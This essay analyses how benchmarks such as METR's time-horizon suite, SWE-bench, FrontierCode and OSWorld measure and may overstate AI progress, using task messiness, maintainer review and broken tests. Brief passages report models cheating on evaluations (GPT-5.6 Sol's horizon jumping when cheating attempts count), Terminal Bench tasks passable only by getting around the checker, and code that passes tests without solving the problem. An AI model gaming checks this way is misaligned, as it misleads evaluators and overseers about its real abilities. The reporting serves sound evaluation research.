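METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 should then be as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. In their version, the logarithm of the odds of success is

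*α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*),

where *α* is the model's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's method is the special case in which *f* is a straight line.

They found that *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three minutes. To check that the flexible curve was not fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted both versions to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The flexible curve predicted better on all 12 measures. It improved most on models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

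In the flat region, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the time horizon, so part of the apparent progress in the GPT-4 period comes from the scale. The long-run trend changes much less, because the two versions give nearly the same results for the strongest models and differ only slightly for the weakest.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, *α*, without converting them into human time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's published horizons, the two were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore measure the models' general ability at software tasks better than it measures human time. A forecaster can still extend the line, but should be careful about reading its points as hours.

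This uncertainty increases for longer tasks, because *f* may not stay straight beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If it is flat between one week and one month, horizons will grow quickly through that range without much improvement in the models, and if it is steep, progress will appear to stall. Human time also fails to predict difficulty on some tasks. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with their actual prices, which should roughly track the hours of work involved. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa writes in a METR note that the reason is still unclear.

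### When the tasks run out

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. By early 2026, new models failed few of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 16 months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023.

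Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the estimate is uncertain because the position of the 50% point depended on a handful of tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four of them reliably. Some of the random samples METR draws to calculate the confidence interval leave out several of the tasks that the model failed. In those samples, the curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length, so the interval extends much further up than down.

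METR had already tried to avoid saturation with its January 2026 revision, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model is better than its predecessors, but not by how much, and a trend line needs the size of each improvement.

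Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to predict the next point even with a good trend line. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for November, or about 40 hours, which matches January's 80th percentile and is well below the March guess. But METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

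A model's measured time horizon also depends on how precisely the tasks are specified. Cotra mentions that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, and thinks agents' horizon on such extremely well-specified projects was already above 100 hours. METR's tasks leave more for the model to work out. A developer who adds longer tasks to a benchmark could therefore get a longer or shorter horizon for the same model, depending on how detailed the instructions are.

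### The cost of timing long tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR must build much longer ones. These can still be easy to score. For example, a program can test a compiler in minutes, whether it took a day or a year to write. But to calculate a time horizon, someone also has to find out how long a person takes to write the compiler.

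METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Fifty tasks of 40 hours each would then require

50 × 4 × 40 = 8,000 hours

of skilled work, over three times as much as all the baselines in the first study. For tasks that take a month, or 167 hours, the total would be 33,400 hours, nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person. If about half of the attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in the first study, this buys only two usable times per task. A month-long baseline also takes at least a month, during which the horizon of the best models grows by about a fifth at the latest rate.

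Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the cost of timing people on them, but with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the longer tasks keep the benchmark useful for less than four additional months. So even for perfectly verifiable work, measuring the trend in human time eventually becomes too expensive, and METR has probably reached that point.

METR has responded by relying more on estimates of task length. Researchers estimated the lengths of 12% of the tasks in the first version. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the lengths as expert estimates after the January 2026 revision, and most of the lengths in the November update are estimates. Estimates are easy to get, and they do little harm if they are wrong by the same factor at every length. But there are few completed month-long baselines to check them against, so nobody knows whether the error grows with length.

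It is also unclear whose time to measure. One person has to do an hour of debugging alone, because each step depends on the last. Cotra argues that a month-long software project is different because several people can build separate parts at once, and that most projects that take years are collections of shorter tasks. If AI agents can divide up projects this way, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team needs as a better indication of a large project's difficulty, though timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

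## Which work is left out of benchmarks, and does it progress at the same rate?

Most work is excluded from METR's benchmark when someone tries to write it down as a task and decide what counts as success, before anyone is timed doing it.

### Turning a job into a benchmark task

A software company might ask a manager to find out why customers are cancelling their subscriptions and to reduce cancellations. This is ordinary, well-paid work, and a forecaster might want to know when an AI could do it. To include it in a benchmark, a designer has to turn it into a task that every model can attempt under the same conditions.

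Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, gives rules for designing benchmark tasks, based on experience with Terminal Bench, a benchmark of hard tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. A program must check the result, and it must be almost certain to accept correct solutions and catch errors. Designers should reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". As a rough test of whether a task's instructions are clear, two experts working separately should be able to write checking programs from them that accept the same solutions.

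The cancellations job doesn't meet this standard. One expert might count cancellations over the next quarter, while another might check whether the company kept its most profitable customers. A model could pass the first check by making the "cancel" button hard to find. The designer could instead give the model the company's records and ask which subscription plan had the largest rise in cancellations last year. That question has a single answer that the manager would want to know, but finding it is perhaps the first hour of the job.

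Work that depends on private context is also hard to benchmark under Bercovich's rules, which require the test environment to contain everything the agent needs. A manager may remember, for example, that a salesperson promised customers a feature that never arrived. A benchmark designer could put that in a file, but choosing what to include does part of the model's job. When a task's author and a reviewer disagree about whether the instructions are missing something, Bercovich suggests adding the disputed fact and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it only tested whether the agent knew that fact, and Bercovich considers it weak. This makes sense for a benchmark of technical skill, but finding out the missing fact is often the hard part of office work.

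A writer at Epoch AI went through a year's emails and asked why AI had not handled them. Current models could have written the sentences, but they lacked private context, such as whether the writer wanted the job on offer or what two people had said in an earlier conversation about a project. Coding tasks can depend on private context too. One repair that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own code required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer about five minutes, and three models from 2024 failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

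The manager also has to work with other people. Bercovich wants a task to behave the same way every time, so he rules out tasks that rely on live external services, and a colleague is less predictable than a website. Another AI model could play the colleague, but the scores would then depend on that model, and measuring a trend would require using the same model for years. METR has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a person. Thomas Kwa writes that this makes it unclear whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or entirely alone.

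Even if everyone agreed to judge the job by cancellations after six months, the time horizon of the best models would have more than tripled by the time the score was available, at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

The last obstacle is that benchmarks often need repeated runs. METR runs each model six times on every task, which isn't possible when the work has lasting consequences, such as a company losing customers. Tasks that avoid all these problems still take a lot of effort to build. Some Terminal Bench tasks took months of discussion and well over 40 hours of work by an author and a reviewer.

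### What designers choose to measure

Benchmarks could include some of the work they now leave out. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) set out what a government agency would need from a benchmark before it let AI agents do its work. In their view, the tasks should be realistic, come from the public sector or face the same legal demands, and form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. They compared a language model's labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers, then used the model to classify about 1,300.

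No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, logistics and climate finance. Of the papers, 20.7% reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both.

The lack of a complete benchmark is not very surprising, because Rystrøm and colleagues set their criteria without considering whether anyone could build a benchmark that met them all. The count of eight is also rough, because the language model made labelling errors that push it in opposite directions. On the sample, the model labelled 27% of papers as process-based, compared with 9% for people, and 15% as public-sector, compared with 24% for people.

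The figure for costs is more informative, because four out of five papers omit them even though anyone who runs an agent can record them. Government work also tends to be repetitive and well documented, which should make it easier to turn into tasks. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that designers follow "paths of least resistance", such as the conventions of computer science and whatever data are available. If so, work can be missing from benchmarks even when it isn't especially hard to score.

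Designers also choose tasks according to how much progress they expect. According to METR, most benchmark developers, itself included, mainly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. This is reasonable, since a benchmark on which every model scores zero is of little use. But it also means designers have little reason to build benchmarks for work on which AI makes no progress, so published trends leave that work out. Average progress could therefore be faster across published benchmarks than across all work. The size of this bias is hard to calculate because there is no complete list of work from which designers draw their samples. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had no rigid selection criteria.

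### How METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answers and reduces the need for value judgements. No task involves working with or against other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake can ruin very few of them, partly because timing people on such tasks would cost more. Finally, the environment usually stays much the same unless the agent changes it, whereas a company's customers and competitors keep acting while its manager works.

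To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers defined the 16 messiness factors. Two contractors and a researcher then judged which factors each of the longer tasks had. The table shows how five of the factors apply to the cancellations job.

| Factor | What Kwa and colleagues mean by it | In the cancellations job |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resource | For example, the agent has only a few guesses | The company can't change its prices every week |
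| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker worker could easily make an early error that permanently lowers the score | Customers who leave may never return |
| Difficult counterfactuals | A computer system sometimes slows down by itself, so the agent can't easily tell if its own change was to blame | Cancellations may fall because a competitor raised its prices |
| Implicit requirements | A small language model meets the stated target but is too slow to be useful | Hiding the "cancel" button lowers the number but angers customers |
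| Information seeking | The agent has to probe an unfamiliar system | The manager has to ask what the salespeople promised |

The whole job would probably score about 12 out of 16. A good research paper would score 9 to 15, and METR's tasks average 3.2.

### Do messier tasks improve more slowly?

Messier tasks tend to be longer. To separate the two effects, Kwa and colleagues predicted the average success rate on each task from its length, then tested whether messiness explained the difference between the actual and predicted rates. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251).

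This shows a difference in level. To look for a difference in the rate of progress, the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and followed each over time. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier half had levelled off or was much slower.

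However, equal gains in percentage points don't have to mean equal doubling times. In an invented example using METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes 3.7 doublings of the time horizon, while raising it from 40% to 80% takes 3.0. If the messier half of the tasks started lower, as in this example, its horizon may have grown slightly faster. The result is evidence against a large slowdown on the messier half of METR's tasks, but it is too coarse to show that the two halves progress at the same rate.

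In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, Witkin draws a much more negative conclusion from the same data. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because the messier tasks are more realistic.

The 30% figure must combine tasks of all lengths, since success on the short messy tasks rose by 40 points and so reached at least 40%. The messier half contains more of the long tasks, which models would often fail even if the tasks were clean. The figure therefore exaggerates the effect of messiness, although the regression confirms that the effect exists. The figure covers models released up to spring 2025.

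Defenders of METR's graph reply that models can be at a low level and still improve quickly, since an error shared by every task leaves the slope unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between tasks. Of the 35 task groups Witkin could identify, 11 have public solutions, which models may have memorized. Witkin also thinks that people with the right expertise would save more time on the long tasks than on the short ones, and that METR's range of task lengths is therefore too wide.

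That last objection could change the rate, but probably not hugely over the long run. Suppose experts needed only a tenth of the listed time on the longest tasks and the full time on the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 would then be 276 days instead of 207. Memorization is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how much it helped each model.

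### The missing high scores

None of METR's tasks scored above 8 for messiness, so its data can't show how well AI performs on tasks that would score 12, or how quickly it is improving on them. Statisticians call this a restricted range.

To predict the level of success on messier work, a forecaster could try extending the regression line. The cancellations job scores 12 for messiness, 8.8 points above METR's average task. Each point lowers the predicted success rate by 8.1 percentage points, so the job's rate should be 71 percentage points below that of a task of average messiness and the same length. If models succeed on 75% of those average tasks, the prediction for the job is 4%. If they succeed on 50%, it is −21%, which is impossible. The straight line has to bend somewhere before 12, and METR has no tasks in that range to show where.

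The rate of progress is even harder to extrapolate to messier tasks, because a difference too small to notice among fairly clean tasks could become large among messy ones. Suppose the doubling time is seven months for tasks with a messiness of 2 and eight months for tasks with a messiness of 5. This difference would be hard to detect in METR's data, since the confidence interval for the overall doubling time is more than two months wide. If the doubling time kept rising by a third of a month per point, it would be 10.3 months at a messiness of 12. Over five years, the horizon would double 8.6 times at a messiness of 2 and 5.8 times at 12, so the ratio between the two horizons would grow almost sevenfold. The rate could equally well be the same at every level of messiness.

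One of the 16 factors is whether scoring is not purely automatic, but all of METR's tasks have automatic scores, so this factor could hardly vary. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of needing a human judge. Because the factors are added up, a task can also reach a total of 5 without involving other people, and its results may not carry over to a task that gets its 5 points from meetings and negotiations.

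The factors also don't always have the expected effect on AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task in which the agent searches a computer's files for a fact in the "AR report". They made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and no longer saying which document to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows why the things that make work hard for people may be a poor guide to what is hard for AI.

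The researchers also chose factors they thought would affect the performance of then-current models, so the measured effect may be too large in general and may not apply to models released much later.

### Comparing time horizons across domains

In July 2025, METR looked at other domains to learn about work outside its own tasks. It ran no new experiments and instead chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

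Most of these benchmarks have only an overall published percentage score for each model. METR usually estimates the time horizon and the slope of the success curve from results on individual tasks. Here it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if every task takes a person two minutes and a model scores 23%, its horizon is 30 seconds, two doublings below the task length. When METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method. METR used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

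| Domain | Time horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, because longer videos were hardly more difficult | None |

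METR found no domain in which time horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially. But it had very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether those would catch up or stagnate.

Newer scores suggest that computer use, then about two years behind software, was improving at least as fast. OSWorld is one of the computer-use benchmarks METR included, and people complete about 72% of its tasks. Epoch AI gave the best AI score in spring 2025 as 42.5%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). With METR's assumed slope of 0.6, that increase takes about 3.5 doublings, or one about every four months over roughly 15 months. The calculation is rough, partly because the test changed in between.

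OSWorld's tasks are simple, and half take people less than two minutes. Epoch AI reports that the successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5, a model from the first half of 2026, levels off at about 13%. According to *OSWorld2.0*, agents fail less because of trouble with the mouse or coding than because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, and guess when they should ask the user. The new tasks are about 50 times longer than the old ones, so length alone could explain much of the low score. Still, the new benchmark includes some of the messiness that METR's tasks lack, and later scores can be compared with this one to measure a trend.

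Time horizons differ widely even between domains that are easy to score. Epoch AI points out that if researchers had used chess to measure AI in the early 1990s, they could have estimated horizons of hours or days. Kwa's note for METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A forecaster who knows only that a kind of work can be scored therefore knows very little about AI's time horizon on it.

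All the domains in METR's comparison were scorable, including the slow ones. OSWorld comes with an evaluation function, as Epoch AI describes, and a self-driving car's failures can be counted. So the comparison shows how progress varies only among kinds of work that someone has managed to score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't test.

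Self-driving was the only domain for which METR's data did not come from a benchmark, and it showed the slowest progress. This may suggest that progress is slower outside benchmarks, but it is a single case, measured by a different method, and driving has its own difficulties, such as the need for extreme reliability.

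## Does passing an automatic check mean the work is good?

Even in software, the best-measured domain, an automatic grader usually checks only part of what a client wants. Tests show what a program does, but the client may also want documentation, code that other programmers can easily change, and a solution to the problem behind the request.

### Working code that a maintainer would reject

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from an open-source project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The model had to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to the channel programs use for error messages, and then use it for every warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error channel.

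Users see the same text either way, so both versions would pass a test that compares the output. But if the maintainers later edited LOG_WARNING to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. Claude's version therefore fails the benchmark's criteria.

Code can also pass its tests while solving too narrow a problem. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a bug that exists in two similar, nearby parts of the code, though the instructions mention it in only one. A test for the reported bug passes once the model fixes that part, even if the bug remains in the other.

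### Grading the same work twice

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with holistic review, in which an expert judges whether the whole piece of work is usable, on the same code. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none ready to merge into the project's official code.

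Only four of the 15 attempts passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. Attempts that failed the maintainers' tests had poor documentation and formatting about as often, so passing those tests indicated little about the rest of the work.

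Four attempts are too few to estimate the share that a maintainer would accept. Even if the true share were 40%, there would be a 13% chance that none of the four would be accepted. Also, the reviewers were METR's own staff, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Solutions are scored by tests from the people who originally fixed the problems. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

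METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. It also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Some rejections therefore reflect the reviewer's taste more than the code. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

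After this correction, the models' average merge rate was 24 percentage points below their average test score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Its averages imply a rejection rate of about 42% with the correction and 60% without it. The correction assumes that reviewers are equally strict about human and AI work. If some maintainers recognized the human changes from their own projects, the 68% acceptance rate for those changes is too high and the correction is too small.

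The maintainers rejected changes mainly for poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Claude models.

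METR's study measures how far a test score overstates the usefulness of a first draft. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems.

The problem also occurs outside code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though two of them lead its capability index.

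### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

METR's maintainers would have to review new code changes for each model. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to record maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, along with criteria for accepting a solution. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

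Different graders check different criteria:

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Runs tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names the solution uses |
| Did the model write useful tests? | Runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail |
| Does the change touch only what it must? | Checks which files changed and by how much |
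| Does the code follow the project's conventions? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criterion |

Writing such criteria takes much more work than writing tests. For each task, the author must try to earn a passing score with deliberately bad work, then write a valid but unusual solution to see if the grader wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version. If a maintainer needed half an hour to review one attempt, reviewing five attempts at every task would take 375 hours per model, so the reusable criteria would save labour after about 16 models.

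Cognition has already changed the standard. It released the first version in June 2026 and FrontierCode 2.0 in October, with larger tasks, more projects and 43% more blockers per task. Fortunately, Cognition scored the same eight models on version 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.1. These are five of them:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
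| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The top two models lost about ten points on the new version, and the others lost 19 to 27. A forecaster using version 1.1 would have put Kimi K3 ten points behind Claude Opus 5.5 instead of 28. The new version has both harder tasks and stricter criteria, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the change.

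Cognition has a conflict of interest, because it also develops SWE-2 and advertised that model's FrontierCode score in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). But SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models in the new version.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its solutions cleared every blocker, and the share is probably higher, because a solution can clear them all and still lose points for minor faults. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of its changes that maintainers would merge.

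The criteria may also be stricter than the projects' own practice. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle errors in the merged code. METR's maintainers judged merged human work similarly strictly. To settle what a FrontierCode score means, maintainers would need to review a sample of new models' changes every year or so, without knowing the scores.

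### When the check rejects good work

Tests can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, a name that never appears in the instructions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem did not describe. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

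The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

Models can sometimes get past this limit because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the instructions left out but the tests required, and that had appeared in the project's release notes. The same flawed test can therefore fail one model's good work and pass another model's work because that model remembered the original fix.

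OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that incomplete work passes. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, at least ten of those 80 points come from broken tasks, though some of the solutions to those tasks may still be good.

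METR's maintainers found much less evidence of good work being rejected. They looked at failed changes for 27 SWE-bench problems and thought the tests had rejected valid work on only one. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular change was good, and an unfair test can still reject a bad change. METR also didn't choose the 27 problems at random. If wrongful rejections are more common than METR assumed, the true merge rates are higher than its estimates.

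Similar errors occur when AI agents operate a computer through its screen. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models and two groups of people judged whether the agents had failed. Dong and colleagues concluded that 15.3% of the failures were scored wrongly. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the 150 cases, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery information. The error rate ranged from zero on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others, though each of those two contributed only about 24 failures. The study did not examine recorded successes, so its figures can't show whether the overall scores are too low.

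Benchmark builders make this problem worse when they look for tasks that no model can solve, because broken tasks pass that filter too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines 639 tasks proposed for the third version of Terminal Bench. No model had legitimately solved 125 of them. In 14 of these, the task author's own solution failed. In eight, technical faults caused at least half of the failures, and another four could be passed only by getting around the checker. For 21 more, there was too little evidence to tell whether a solution was possible.

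That left 78 tasks that seem to be solvable but unsolved. Even for these, the evidence is often weak, since only 25 had at least two successful runs of the author's solution. All 18 attempts at one of the excluded tasks ended in a technical failure before the agent could do any real work. On a leaderboard, that task would have the same score of zero as a hard mathematical problem.

Defective tasks make up a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that ten tasks in a benchmark of 100 are impossible. They account for a seventh of the failures of a model that solves 30 tasks, and half the failures of one that solves 80. An error rate that Dong and colleagues measured on older agents' failures may therefore be much too low for newer agents.

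### What happens to the forecast

Let *s* be the share of passing changes that a maintainer would accept. If *s* is the same for tasks of every length, the merge rate is *s* times the pass rate, and a model reaches a 50% merge rate on tasks where its pass rate is

0.5 / *s*.

With *s* = 0.6, close to METR's corrected estimate, a model needs a pass rate of 83% for half its work to be mergeable. On METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6, a model reaches that rate on tasks 2.7 doublings shorter than its ordinary time horizon. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon for mergeable work would be almost a year behind the benchmark horizon. If *s* were 0.8, the delay would be less than four months. If *s* were below 0.5, less than half the model's work would be mergeable even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 50% horizon for mergeable work.

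Unless *s* is constant, it alters the trend as well as adding a delay. Over two years, the benchmark horizon would double 5.6 times. If *s* fell from 0.8 to 0.6 over that period, the horizon for mergeable work would double only 3.7 times, or once every 195 days. If *s* rose from 0.6 to 0.8, that horizon would double every 99 days.

METR's 2026 study appears to be the only one that has measured, across several generations of models, the share of passing changes that maintainers accept. It found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). A constant share would produce nearly the same gap, so the gap is not good evidence that the share fell. The published averages imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had accepted 58% of passing changes throughout, merge rates would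 have risen by 16 points a year.

METR also calculated time horizons by both standards. The horizon gap is the time horizon on a benchmark divided by the time horizon on some other body of work, in this case changes that maintainers would merge.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Horizon gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
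| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

Horizons are clearly longer when measured by tests, but the gap does not change steadily. SWE-bench has few long tasks and only rough estimates of their length, and METR considers the difference in doubling times too uncertain to interpret. The merge-rate results also depend on which projects and models are included. Merge rates rose faster than test scores for scikit-learn but more slowly for the other two projects. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

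The study's newest model is from September 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives some indirect evidence, reporting more recent scores on both kinds of benchmark for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which replaced it at the top of the rankings. The score rose from 69.2% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which relies on tests, and from 13.4% to 29.3% on FrontierCode's hardest tasks. Models evidently also got better at producing mergeable work, but the benchmarks contain different tasks, so these scores can't be used to calculate *s*.

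How evaluators score passes obtained by cheating can matter even more than code quality. According to eWeek (2026), METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The two estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings.

Cognition could supply much of the missing evidence on *s*. FrontierCode checks separately whether a change works and whether it meets the maintainer's other demands, so Cognition could publish, for each model, the share of working changes that clear all the other blockers. If it kept the tasks and criteria fixed for a few years, forecasters could see whether that share was rising or falling.

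## Do tasks improve faster because they can be checked?

Benchmark builders use automatic graders to score models, and AI developers can use the same kind of program to train them. The tasks with the best trend data may therefore also be the ones that models practise most. METR suggested in 2025 that the popularity of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) might make AI better at work that a program can score than at other work. If so, measured trends show how fast AI improves at tasks that suit this kind of training.

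Thomas Kwa's note for METR explains why benchmark builders can't easily avoid this problem. Developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training environment, and they train their models heavily on such environments. To avoid overstating real-world ability at all, a gradable task has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, and Kwa thinks this is hard to achieve. Keeping a benchmark secret stops models from memorizing its answers, but developers can still train them on similar tasks.

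### One step of training

RLVR repeats a cycle of attempt, check, reward and update. In a common version, the model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, say eight. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, and the reward *r* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each attempt's own reward:

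*A* = *r* − average *r*.

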